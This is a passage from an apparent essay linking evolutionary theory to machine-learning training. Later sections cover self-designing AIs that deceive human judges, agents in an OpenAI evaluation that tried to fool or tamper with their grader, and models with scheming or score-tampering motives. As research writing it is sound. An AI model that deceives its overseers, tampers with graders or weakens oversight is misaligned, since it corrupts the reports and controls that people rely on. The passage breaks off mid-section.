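Without noise or connection costs, the networks at first got better at producing both the three targets and the rest of the set. Later, they kept improving on the three targets but got worse at the others, as an overfitted model does. Noise delayed this decline, and a cost for strong connections prevented it. Engineers use the same remedies in machine learning, where they call a cost for strong connections L2 regularization and a cost for each connection L1 regularization.

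The penalty on each connection worked best because it removed links that the network did not need. With only three targets, two parts may happen to change together, and a network can store that coincidence as a connection between them. Traits within one part always change together, so the benefit of connecting them outweighs the penalty. Without the accidental links, the parts can combine freely. When the researchers kept these sparse networks fixed and let only the initial gene activity evolve, populations reached new targets much faster than those without a connection penalty.

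The results depend on favourable settings. The researchers adjusted the noise and the penalties to the levels that worked best. If the penalty was too low, the networks overfitted, and if it was too high, they did not learn even the original three targets. The targets also consisted of independent parts, which suits a network with few connections. The simulation therefore shows that selection can produce gene networks that generalise, but not how often it has done so in nature.

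Richard Watson, who worked on the study, and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry have argued more broadly that evolution can learn from past environments in the same sense that a neural network learns from examples. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) applies this idea to populations stuck on a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness although much fitter forms exist further away. If each gene controls one trait, a population can stay there indefinitely. But when past selection has shaped a gene network, a mutation can change several traits together, in combinations that worked before, and skip the poor forms in between.

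### Do genomes and networks favour simple outcomes?

Even if every mutation of a genome is equally likely, some forms will appear far more often than others, because many more genomes produce them. For example, if a genome has 20 binary digits and a shape requires particular values for 5 of them, the other 15 can vary freely, so 2^15, or 32,768, genomes produce that shape. Only 32 genomes produce a shape that requires particular values for 15 digits.

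Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that simple forms usually have this advantage because they need fewer instructions. They compare mutation to monkeys typing at random. A monkey is very unlikely to type a particular sequence of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 correct characters are enough to print "01" 500 times. For many systems that turn inputs into outputs, theorists have derived an upper limit on how often random inputs produce an output:

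probability of an output ≤ 2^(−a × complexity − b)

Here a and b are constants for the system, and complexity is roughly the length of the shortest description of the output. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together according to rules in a genome. They selected for shapes made of exactly 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 possible shapes, 17 have the highest degrees of symmetry. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved, some 230,000 times their share of the possibilities. Since all 16-tile shapes were equally fit, selection cannot explain why the symmetric ones were so common.

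They also found it in natural molecules. Protein complexes are much more symmetrical than the range of possible structures would suggest. For RNA molecules of 30 units, about 3 million folded structures are possible, but only 17,603 appeared in a database of natural RNA. Each structure's frequency in the database had a correlation of 0.71 with how often random sequences folded into it.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports a similar bias in Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes. It also cautions that clear evidence will be harder to get for the development of real bodies, because biologists cannot easily count the forms that could have evolved but did not.

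Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf objected that asymmetry can be useful, as in brains whose two halves do different jobs. Johnston and colleagues accepted this in a reply, noting that functional asymmetries occur at every scale of life. They expect simple forms to come first, and rarer, more complex ones to evolve later if they work better. A form that appears often must still work well enough to survive. In the original paper, they also acknowledge that the bias toward simple forms may be weak for traits affected by many genes, since their variation may be more even.

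The same argument may apply to neural networks. Johnston and colleagues cite studies in which random parameter settings mostly produced simple input-output rules, and gradient training found particular rules about as often as random settings did. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one. This may help explain why networks generalise, but it tells us less about reinforcement learning on a language model, which starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. An answer that is simple for the pretrained model may not have a short description in any other sense.

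### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which functions selection can reach in a realistic time. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats an organism as a rule that responds to conditions. For example, a cell may produce a protein or not depending on which other proteins are present. Each of n conditions is either present or absent, and there is an *ideal function* that gives the best response to every combination. If we write the two responses as +1 and −1, a rule's performance is:

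performance = average of (ideal response × actual response)

A rule's performance is 1 if it is always right, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong. In each generation, selection compares the performance of a limited number of mutants over a limited number of experiences. It chooses a clearly better mutant if there is one, and otherwise keeps a rule about as good as the present one.

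A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting rule, with resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of n. For example, the population can grow as n², which is 1,600 with 40 conditions, but not as 2^n, which is about a trillion.

Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. *Parity functions*, which respond if an odd number of certain conditions are present, are not evolvable. The table compares the two when only conditions 1 and 4 matter. Each rule has the same form as its target but may use the wrong conditions.

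| Conditions the rule uses | Performance if the target is "both present" | Performance if the target is "an odd number present" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

For the first target, a rule that uses one of the right conditions scores higher than one that uses a wrong condition, so selection can find the right conditions one at a time. For parity, every rule except the right one scores 0. Changing a single relevant condition always reverses the correct answer, so a rule that leaves out even one of them is right exactly half the time. Selection therefore cannot find the conditions one at a time, just as it cannot build a phrase gradually when only the complete phrase earns credit.

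Other kinds of rule do not help. For any rule with responses of +1 and −1, the squares of its performances against all 2^n parity functions add up to 1, so it can score 0.1 or more against at most 100 of them. With 40 conditions there are about a trillion possible targets, so nearly all mutants perform too close to zero for selection to favor one over another.

A learner that can examine individual examples can learn a parity function much more easily. Each example gives an equation about which conditions matter, and slightly more than 40 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 40. Selection cannot use this method, because an organism's reproductive success combines all its experiences into one total.

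In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that a class of functions can evolve through selection on such totals if and only if a learner can find its functions efficiently through *correlational statistical queries*, a result that *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) restates. In such a query, the learner chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the approximate average of the product of that function and the ideal response. Measuring a mutant's performance is one query of this kind. Conversely, Feldman showed how to design mutations whose success depends on the answer to a query. The 2010 paper proves that the same classes remain evolvable if the ideal function changes slowly.

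Gradient training has a similar limit if it uses only averages. When the reward is the ideal response times the model's response, the slope of the average reward with respect to any weight is the average product of the ideal response and the slope of the model's response. Apart from scale, this is also a correlational query. The gradient is almost the same for nearly every parity function, so it gives little information about which one is correct. Training on small batches can sometimes avoid this limit because individual examples then affect the updates.

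Parity becomes easy if selection rewards intermediate stages. Suppose selection first favours responding to one particular condition, then to the parity of that condition and a second, then to the parity of those two and a third. Only one condition is new at each stage, so for 40 conditions there are at most 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 possibilities to test. EQU in the Avida experiment is a parity function of two digits, with the answer reversed. Valiant suggests that evolution generally works in such stages, each building on earlier ones, and that living things are modular because selection can find only limited kinds of functions at each stage.

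Valiant's theory requires the environment to provide a series of goals, each within reach of the last and useful in itself, but does not explain where such a series comes from. It also simplifies evolution by having one rule survive each generation, although Valiant describes ways to represent a varied population and the exchange of genes. Because the theory distinguishes only between polynomial and exponential growth, a function can be evolvable in theory but still take too long for a real species to evolve.

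What can evolve also depends on how fitness reflects errors. Feldman later showed that certain rules based on weighted sums are evolvable under any distribution of conditions if fitness reflects the size of each error, not just whether the response was right or wrong. In the process he described, performance never has to decline.

### Language models as a source of mutations

In recent systems for discovering algorithms, a language model writes variants of a program and an automatic test selects among them. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop as an imitation of natural selection. The language model modifies some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Later prompts then use the high-scoring programs.

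AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also discovered a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

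These mutations are informed rather than blind, because the language model was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics and can propose a known technique or correct an obvious fault. The prompt may also include the scores of earlier programs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls such models mutation operators with knowledge of the field. It gives two reasons for not simply asking a model for the finished algorithm. Many of the model's programs look plausible but fail when run, and people rarely discover an algorithm in a single step.

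Selection helps with both problems. The test removes programs that fail, and the database preserves partial progress. Suppose a program needs five improvements, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of making each one whenever it rewrites the program. It would make all five in a single rewrite about once in 3.2 million attempts. If each improvement raises the score and the system keeps it, the model needs about 100 attempts on average, even when the improvements have to come in a fixed order.

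To measure how much this accumulation matters, Google DeepMind compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always gave the language model the same starting program. The full system did better on both tasks tested, matrix multiplication and a problem about packing spheres. This is good evidence that, at least on those tasks, selection adds something that repeated sampling does not.

Newer systems vary in how many evolutionary mechanisms they use. AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into separate populations, called islands, to maintain variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also uses islands and adds a form of crossover, in which the model draws on several earlier programs to write a new one. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) is much simpler. It makes one language-model call per round, uses no database or islands, and keeps only the best program for finding circle packings. For $28,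 the system broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings. A large population is therefore not always necessary, though it may still help on problems where reaching the best program requires going through worse ones first.

Similar methods have produced new results in combinatorics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) studies how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain while avoiding a forbidden pattern. It builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, and notes that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries without training the language model on the problem. Selection in AlphaEvolve changes the stored programs, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning change the model's weights.

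Selection can only choose among the ideas that the language model proposes. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can limit progress on broader scientific problems. Its system, DeepEvolve, therefore researches a problem before writing code. It also uses a separate agent to fix errors.

AlphaEvolve also relies heavily on people. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, explains that a programmer has to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Choosing these well can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Like Lenski and colleagues, who rewarded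 the simpler logic functions, these experts were providing a series of steps that selection could follow.

In most of these systems, the language model writes each candidate in a single request, without being able to run it. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead uses an agent that keeps working on a program and runs its own experiments between formal evaluations. The agent can discard bad ideas before the outer loop scores them, so some of the selection happens within the step that produces new variants.

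## Does natural selection have an objective, as training does?

AlphaEvolve's evaluator gives a program the same score however many similar programs are already in the database. Most proofs that connect evolution with learning likewise assume that fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population. Under the replicator equation, average reward is certain to rise only if each action's reward is fixed, and the argument that small blind mutations follow a gradient requires a fixed score for each genome. In nature, the number of offspring an organism leaves often depends on the traits of the organisms around it. Selection can then make a population less fit, or make it cycle through the same states.

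### How selection can lower average fitness

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, play once, and leave one offspring for each point they score. Offspring behave as their parent did. If 90% cooperate, a cooperator leaves an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring and a defector leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population's average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89.

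| Generation | Share of cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, but the average number of offspring falls towards 1 as defectors take over. Among the insects, the average rose as dark ones spread, because a dark insect left three offspring no matter how many others were dark.

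Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, split the rate of change in average fitness into the variance in fitness, as in Fisher's theorem, and the effect of the types' changing shares on each type's fitness. With 90% cooperators and the continuous replicator equation, the first part is +0.325 and the second is −0.530, so average fitness falls at a rate of 0.205. *The purpose of adaptation* describes the same conflict in words. Selection favours selfish individuals because they are fitter, but as selfishness spreads, everyone's social environment gets worse.

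Paul Turner and Lin Chao saw something similar in a virus that infects bacteria. They grew it in the laboratory under conditions in which several viruses often infected the same cell, and its fitness first rose and then fell.

The gain and the loss can also cancel, as in an example from Svensson and Connallon, restated here with insects. Suppose a pale insect always leaves two offspring. A dark one leaves three when dark insects are rare, but birds learn to look for them, so the number falls by twice the share of insects that are dark. Average fitness rises from 2 to 2.125 when a quarter of the insects are dark, then falls back to 2 when half are. At that point the two colours are equally fit, so selection stops.

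Fitness can depend on the population without doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* recounts Fisher's explanation of why the sexes tend to be equally common. Every child has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female. Parents who produce more sons then have more grandchildren, so males become more common until the numbers are equal.

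### Selection in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. One player's win is the other's loss, so the population's average score is always 0. Under the replicator equation, the three types grow at these rates, relative to their current shares:

- rock: share of scissors − share of paper
- paper: share of rock − share of scissors
- scissors: share of paper − share of rock

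The three growth rates add to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. Suppose the shares are 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. Rock shrinks at a rate of 10%, paper grows at 15% and scissors shrinks at 5%. As paper becomes common, scissors begins to grow, then rock, and the population returns to its starting shares. Garrido-Merchán simulated this case for 50,000 small steps, and the product changed by only 0.015%.

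If selection moves the shares around a closed loop, it has no fixed objective, meaning no function of the shares that it always raises. The shares are the same at the end of the loop as at the beginning, so any function of them has the same value at both points.

Strains of the bacterium *E. coli* can form such a cycle, as *Spatial structure* explains. Some strains release a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistance slows growth, so sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones, and resistant strains outcompete the toxin producers. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes these cycles as widespread among microbes but seemingly rare in animals, where the best-known example is the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards.

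A lineage can also lose to its own ancestor. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, examined one of about 600 yeast populations that had evolved for 1,000 generations. New variants had taken over this population four times, yet yeast from the end of the experiment lost when it competed directly with the original strain. The original yeast carried a virus that made it produce a toxin and protected it from that toxin. The lineage lost first the toxin and then the protection, which did little harm until it had to compete with the original strain. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, cite this result as confirmation that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness.

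### Learners that face other learners

The same prisoner's dilemma arithmetic applies to a single learner that cooperates 90% of the time and plays against a copy of itself. If each update treats the copy as a fixed opponent, the learner moves towards defection and its average reward falls from 2.89 to 1.

Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 policy-gradient learners that met in random pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, the learners split into three equal groups, each almost always playing a different move. A few learners kept switching to whatever beat the largest group, which made another group the largest. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt a stag do better than they would by hunting hares, but anyone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. The learners soon settled on hunting hares.

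These cases also make training hard to monitor. In rock-paper-scissors, the average reward stays at zero while the policy keeps changing, so engineers could wrongly conclude that learning has finished. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring *exploitability* instead, or how much an opponent could gain by choosing the best reply to the current policy.

In the 17 × 24 example, RLVR has a fixed criterion, since 408 earns a reward of 1 however often the model gives it. If the model were instead rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, an answer's reward would depend on how often the model gives it. The most common answer at the start is 398, so majority voting would train the model towards a wrong answer. Fixed scores therefore do not separate biology from machine learning. The insects and the answers in RLVR have fixed scores, but competing strains of *E. coli* and learners in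 self-play do not.

### Does evolution maximise fitness?

Biologists often say that natural selection maximises fitness. Fisher's theorem encouraged this idea until, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* recounts, later work showed that average fitness can fall through interactions between types or the mixing of genes. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, lists the conditions under which average fitness does reliably rise in standard models of sexual populations:

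- the fitness differences come from a single gene
- mating is random
- fitness does not depend on how common each type is
- selection acts only through differences in survival

Relaxing any of these can make the result false. Suppose, for example, that organisms with both gene A and gene B, or with neither, leave two offspring, and that organisms with only one of the genes leave one offspring. If half the population has both genes and half has neither, the average is 2 offspring. After random mating with free mixing of the genes, a quarter of the next generation has only one of them, and the average falls to 1.75.

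A different claim is that each organism acts as if it were maximising its own fitness. Defectors in the prisoner's dilemma do this, since each makes the best reply to the others, even though the population's average fitness is at its lowest. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, selection can maximise a quantity only if individuals control it and selection favours genes that increase it. The population's average fitness fails the first condition because no individual controls it.

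The claim about individuals has exceptions too. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant are fitter than either people with none, who lack its protection, or people with two, who have sickle-cell disease. Parents with one copy each can have children with none, one or two, so selection can never give everyone the best combination. A new mutation might eventually remove this obstacle, but Birch points out that this takes time, and the environment may change in the meantime. Birch concludes that biologists should look for conditional principles and show, trait by trait, that the conditions held.

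Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, found an exact condition for evolution to maximise anything. It must be possible to assign one number to each strategy and one to each environment, so that a strategy spreads exactly when the two numbers add up to more than zero. Rock-paper-scissors fails this test. In a population of scissors, rock spreads and paper does not, so rock must have a higher number than paper. But in a population of rock, paper spreads and rock has no advantage, so paper must have a higher number than rock. The prisoner's dilemma passes, with a higher number for defecting than for cooperating, so selection in that game maximises the tendency to defect rather than average fitness.

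What selection maximises also depends on what limits the population, as *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* explains. Suppose one type leaves two offspring at age one, another leaves three at age two, and each dies after breeding. With unlimited room, the early breeders multiply by 2 a year and the late breeders by 1.73, so selection favours the early breeders. If crowding kills enough young to keep the population the same size, breeding early no longer helps, and selection favours the type with three offspring.

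Risk that affects everyone at once also matters. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine many copies of an AI agent, each of which must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, the environment rewards every copy that completes the task, and in the other 20% it rewards every copy that follows the rule. Copies that chose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest leave no successors.

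A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A policy gradient with the same rewards would move towards always choosing the task, because it maximises expected reward. Selection would also favour always choosing the task if each copy's outcome were independent of the others'.

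### Who sets the criterion?

Training has a reward because people chose one, and they can choose badly. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes taught it to produce nonsense symbols. The learning rule had worked as designed, since those outputs earned the reward, but the researchers did not want them.

Fitness in the wild is determined by what leaves descendants. Nobody chooses it, so it can't be mistaken in the way a reward that a designer chooses can. Defectors, for example, are fitter than cooperators no matter how badly the population does as a result.

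Selective breeding lies between natural selection and training. Belyaev decided which foxes could breed, so their fitness depended on his judgement of tameness, and a fox that only seemed tame would have passed. But their fitness also depended on things he did not control, since a tame fox that died young left no cubs. Similarly, someone who trains a model sets the reward, but reward is only one of the causes of an output's relative fitness.

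Selection responds to the rewards an environment gives, whatever its designers intended. Brennan and colleagues show that if a test environment rewards only finished tasks, selection favours agents that always put the task first, even when people would object. They also discuss OpenAI's evaluation, in the summer of 2026, of about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tasks. Investigators found that the agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how the agents acquired that behaviour.

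### Chance in populations and in training

Genetic drift can spread a mutation that has no effect on fitness. Suppose one organism in an asexual population of constant size N has such a mutation. After enough generations, every living member will descend from just one of the original N. Each of those N is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the mutation has a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole population.

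Larger populations produce more mutations, which exactly offsets each mutation's lower chance of spreading. If each of N organisms has a probability u of a new neutral mutation, an average of N × u arise per generation, and a fraction 1/N of those eventually spread to everyone. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at a rate of u per generation in populations of any size, without improving anything.

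Shares fluctuate more in smaller populations. If each offspring in a population of size N has a randomly chosen parent, a type's share in the next generation has variance x(1 − x)/N, where x is its current share. For a type at 10%, the typical change is 3 percentage points in a population of 100 and 0.3 points in a population of 10,000. An advantage much smaller than 1/N has little effect on whether a mutation spreads or dies out, because the random changes outweigh it.

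Cross's learning rule behaves the same way when two actions always earn a reward of 1. The average change in their probabilities is zero, but each draw moves the policy towards the action the learner chose. Eventually one action takes over, and the chance that it is a particular action equals that action's starting probability. If an action has probability p and the step size is α, the change in p from one draw has a variance of α²p(1 − p). One generation of drift in a population of 1/α² organisms has the same variance, so a step size of 0.1 corresponds to 100 organisms and a step size of 0.01 to 10,000.

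Subtracting the average reward as a baseline can remove this drift, because both actions then have an advantage of zero and the policy does not change. GRPO likewise gives every answer an advantage of zero when all the answers in a group are right. But if some are wrong, one right answer can again become more likely than another by chance, as in the simulations by Li and colleagues.

Drift in a wild population depends mainly on the population's size. Noise in training depends on the step size, the number of samples, the baseline and the choice of prompts, all of which engineers can change.

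### AI systems that design their successors

Even when every type has a fixed fitness, selection may fail to raise the average if offspring differ too much from their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with an example from biology called *survival of the flattest*. Picture fitness as a hill whose height depends on an organism's traits. On a narrow peak, most mutations lead to much lower fitness, while on a broad one they do little harm. For bell-shaped hills, the long-run growth of a population around the peak is:

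growth per generation = peak fitness × (2 ÷ (2 + v + √(v² + 4v)))^(d/2)

Here d is the number of traits, and v is the variance of mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide gives 1.36, so the population on the lower peak outcompetes the one on the higher peak. Experiments with viruses support this prediction.

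Harris then replaces random mutation with deliberate design. Each AI program designs successors with fixed probabilities, and people decide how much computing power those successors get, which is the program's fitness. The possible programs form an endless branching tree in which no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. The amount of each program in the next generation is the sum, over its possible parents, of:

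amount of the parent × fitness of the parent × probability that the parent designs this program

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, selection has no effect and fitness falls forever.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its *lineage exponent*, the average growth factor of its line of descendants over many generations. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has grown by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 512. People who allocate computing power by current performance would favour the first program, but the second program's descendants would come to dominate the population.

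Harris's main theorem restores the guarantee by adding two assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of designing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. The population's average fitness then converges to the highest value any lineage can reach.

Suppose that highest value is 2 and η is 10%. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply more slowly. Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so their unlocked successors multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. The best locked copies therefore take over.

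The drawback of this guarantee is that almost the whole population ends up as locked programs, which no longer redesign themselves. Average fitness may not converge under the weaker assumption that each program has a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If fitness has no upper limit, a large share of the population can have very low fitness even with locking.

Harris also considers programs that are judged by people and can sometimes deceive them. If fitness is the sum of real capability and successful deception, and the two vary independently, then under the same assumptions both rise to their highest reachable levels. This follows almost directly from defining fitness as a sum, which is largest when both parts are. The result could change if deception made a program less capable or if people cut off programs they caught deceiving them.

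Harris suggests basing programs' reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, to remove the advantage of deceiving human judges. Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, and the agents in OpenAI's evaluation tried to tamper with their grading system.

The theory leaves out communication between AIs, the merging of code from different lineages, and any response by the programs to one another or to people. It also gives each program a fixed fitness. If programs competed directly, so that each one's success depended on which others were running, the theorem would no longer apply, and average fitness could fall as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

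## Which traits does training select in language models?

Training rewards a language model for its outputs, so selection acts directly on behaviour and only indirectly on the reasoning behind it. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which kinds of reasoning will survive training. It treats selection as acting on *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a language model that affect its actions, such as a habit of checking arithmetic or a desire for a high score. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it.

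A pattern can gain influence by earning reward or by helping the model pass a safety test, because developers also decide which version of a model to release and which to retrain.

How common a pattern is at the start also matters. Suppose one pattern begins at 1% and earns 0.5 more reward than the model's usual behaviour, while another begins at 0.01% and earns 1 more. Under the replicator equation, the second pattern takes 9.2 units of time to become as common as the first. If training stops before then, the first pattern is still more common, even though it earns less reward.

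### Different motives can earn the same reward

Suppose a model writes programs and earns a reward whenever a program passes a set of tests. Several motives could lead it to write programs that pass:

| Motive | What the model aims for | Why it passes the tests | What it might do after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | A useful program | Useful programs usually pass | Write useful programs |
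| Fitness-seeking | A high score, or something close to it | Passing gives a high score | Tamper with whatever produces the score |
| Scheming | Power in the long run | Good scores get it deployed | Weaken human oversight |
| A kludge of habits | Things that went with reward in training | Those things include passing tests | Keep the habits where they no longer help |

If the tests are flawed, a model with the intended motive receives less reward than a model with any of the other three, because it passes up shortcuts that the tests would reward. The other three motives can all lead a model to take the same shortcuts, in which case they all receive the same reward.

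Suppose the kludge starts at 10%, fitness-seeking at 1% and scheming at 0.1%, and all three earn the same reward, which is higher than the reward for anything else the model does. Under the replicator equation, their ratios never change, and they end up at about 90%, 9% and 0.9%. Under the softmax policy gradient, the kludge would become even more common relative to the other two, because that rule more strongly reinforces the more common of two equally rewarded options.

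A model that wants a high score and one that wants power might both cheat on a flawed test, so an engineer who sees only the rewards cannot tell them apart. The difference appears when circumstances change, much as people with different inherited drives make different use of the modern world. Only the model that wants power has a lasting reason to shape how people train its successors.

Other fitness-seeking motives also fit the same training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between models that want a high reward for the current task, models that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and models that want to be deployed regardless of their reward. If developers discard models that they catch cheating, a model that wants to be deployed has a reason not to cheat even where cheating would raise its score.

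### A toy model of reward-seeking

A 2026 blog post, *Physics of RL*, expresses part of this argument in equations. It calls a model a *reward-seeker* if, in many kinds of task, it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. Long training need not produce a reward-seeker, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every situation without having any concept of reward. But researchers have seen reasoning about reward emerge in real training runs, so the post analyses when to expect it.

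The toy model divides answers into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that do not. In each *environment*, meaning one type of training task with its own reward, it tracks three quantities:

- p, the probability that an answer involves reward-seeking
- s, the average reward of those answers, or "reward-seeking skill"
- l, the average reward of all other answers, or "local skill", which comes from habits suited to that environment

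The average reward is then:

average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

If s is greater than l, there is a *skill gap* and training raises p. But both skills also improve, each faster the more often the model uses it. Because p is small at first, nearly all the practice goes to local skill. Both skills have the same upper limit, so local skill can close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common, and training then stops favouring reward-seeking.

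Even with only one environment, training can select reward-seeking over local skill in two cases. Reward-seeking may start far ahead while local skill improves slowly, or the two may start level and reward-seeking skill may improve faster with practice. *Physics of RL* calls this rate of improvement a skill's "learnability".

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Adding training environments can favor traits that transfer between them. If a model learns to reason about its grader more often in one environment, it may do so more often in others, so all the environments can push it towards the same reward-seeking reasoning. A trick for one type of puzzle is less likely to help elsewhere, so each local skill needs its own practice.

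A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in each environment reward-seeking earns 0.2 more on average for 5 units of time, after which local skill has closed the gap. Each environment then contributes a total advantage of 0.2 × 5 = 1. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly and local skill does not transfer at all, these contributions add up. The number of environments that reward-seeking needs to reach 50% depends on the learning rule:

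| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Softmax policy gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 54 | about 5 |
| 0.1% | about 506 | about 7 |
| 0.01% | about 5,009 | about 9 |

*Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the *critical diversity*. Plotted against the starting probability on log-log axes, critical diversity fell roughly on a straight line. The softmax column has this pattern, because making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the number of environments needed by about ten. Under the replicator equation, the number would grow only with the logarithm of the rarity.

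The post then simulated up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The result depends mostly on those two conditions, which the simulations assume. The simulations also rescaled the distances between environments to keep critical diversity within a convenient range, so the slopes of the lines are more meaningful than the numbers of environments.

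The toy model trains on all its environments in parallel until it converges, so adding environments also adds training. A stricter comparison holds total compute fixed. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) predicts that, with compute fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The simplified calculation suggests why. If engineers spread the same amount of training over 100 environments instead of 10, each local skill gets a tenth as much practice, so the skill gap lasts longer. Reward-seeking still gets the same amount of practice, because training in any environment contributes to it. But with too little training, reward-seeking may not become common with either 10 or 100 environments.

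Van der Weij and colleagues' framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. Apollo Research reports that the team's tests on several training pipelines and models of different sizes supported the framework. Even if the measured pressures account for a trait's rise, showing that more varied training produces reward-seeking models would require training runs that differ only in their variety.

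### Forecasting traits in a large training run

A company has already used equations of this kind to forecast traits during the training of a large model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. Before RL, its developers had trained it on example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. They found that the model's behaviour at the end of that stage gave some indication of its behaviour after RL, but that RL could change how common a behaviour was dramatically. Borrowing from population genetics, they made two measurements before RL began:

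- the behaviour's share of the model's answers, π
- its selective advantage, g, which is how far its rewards are above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a GRPO group

They forecast changes in the behaviour's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of π ÷ (1 − π):

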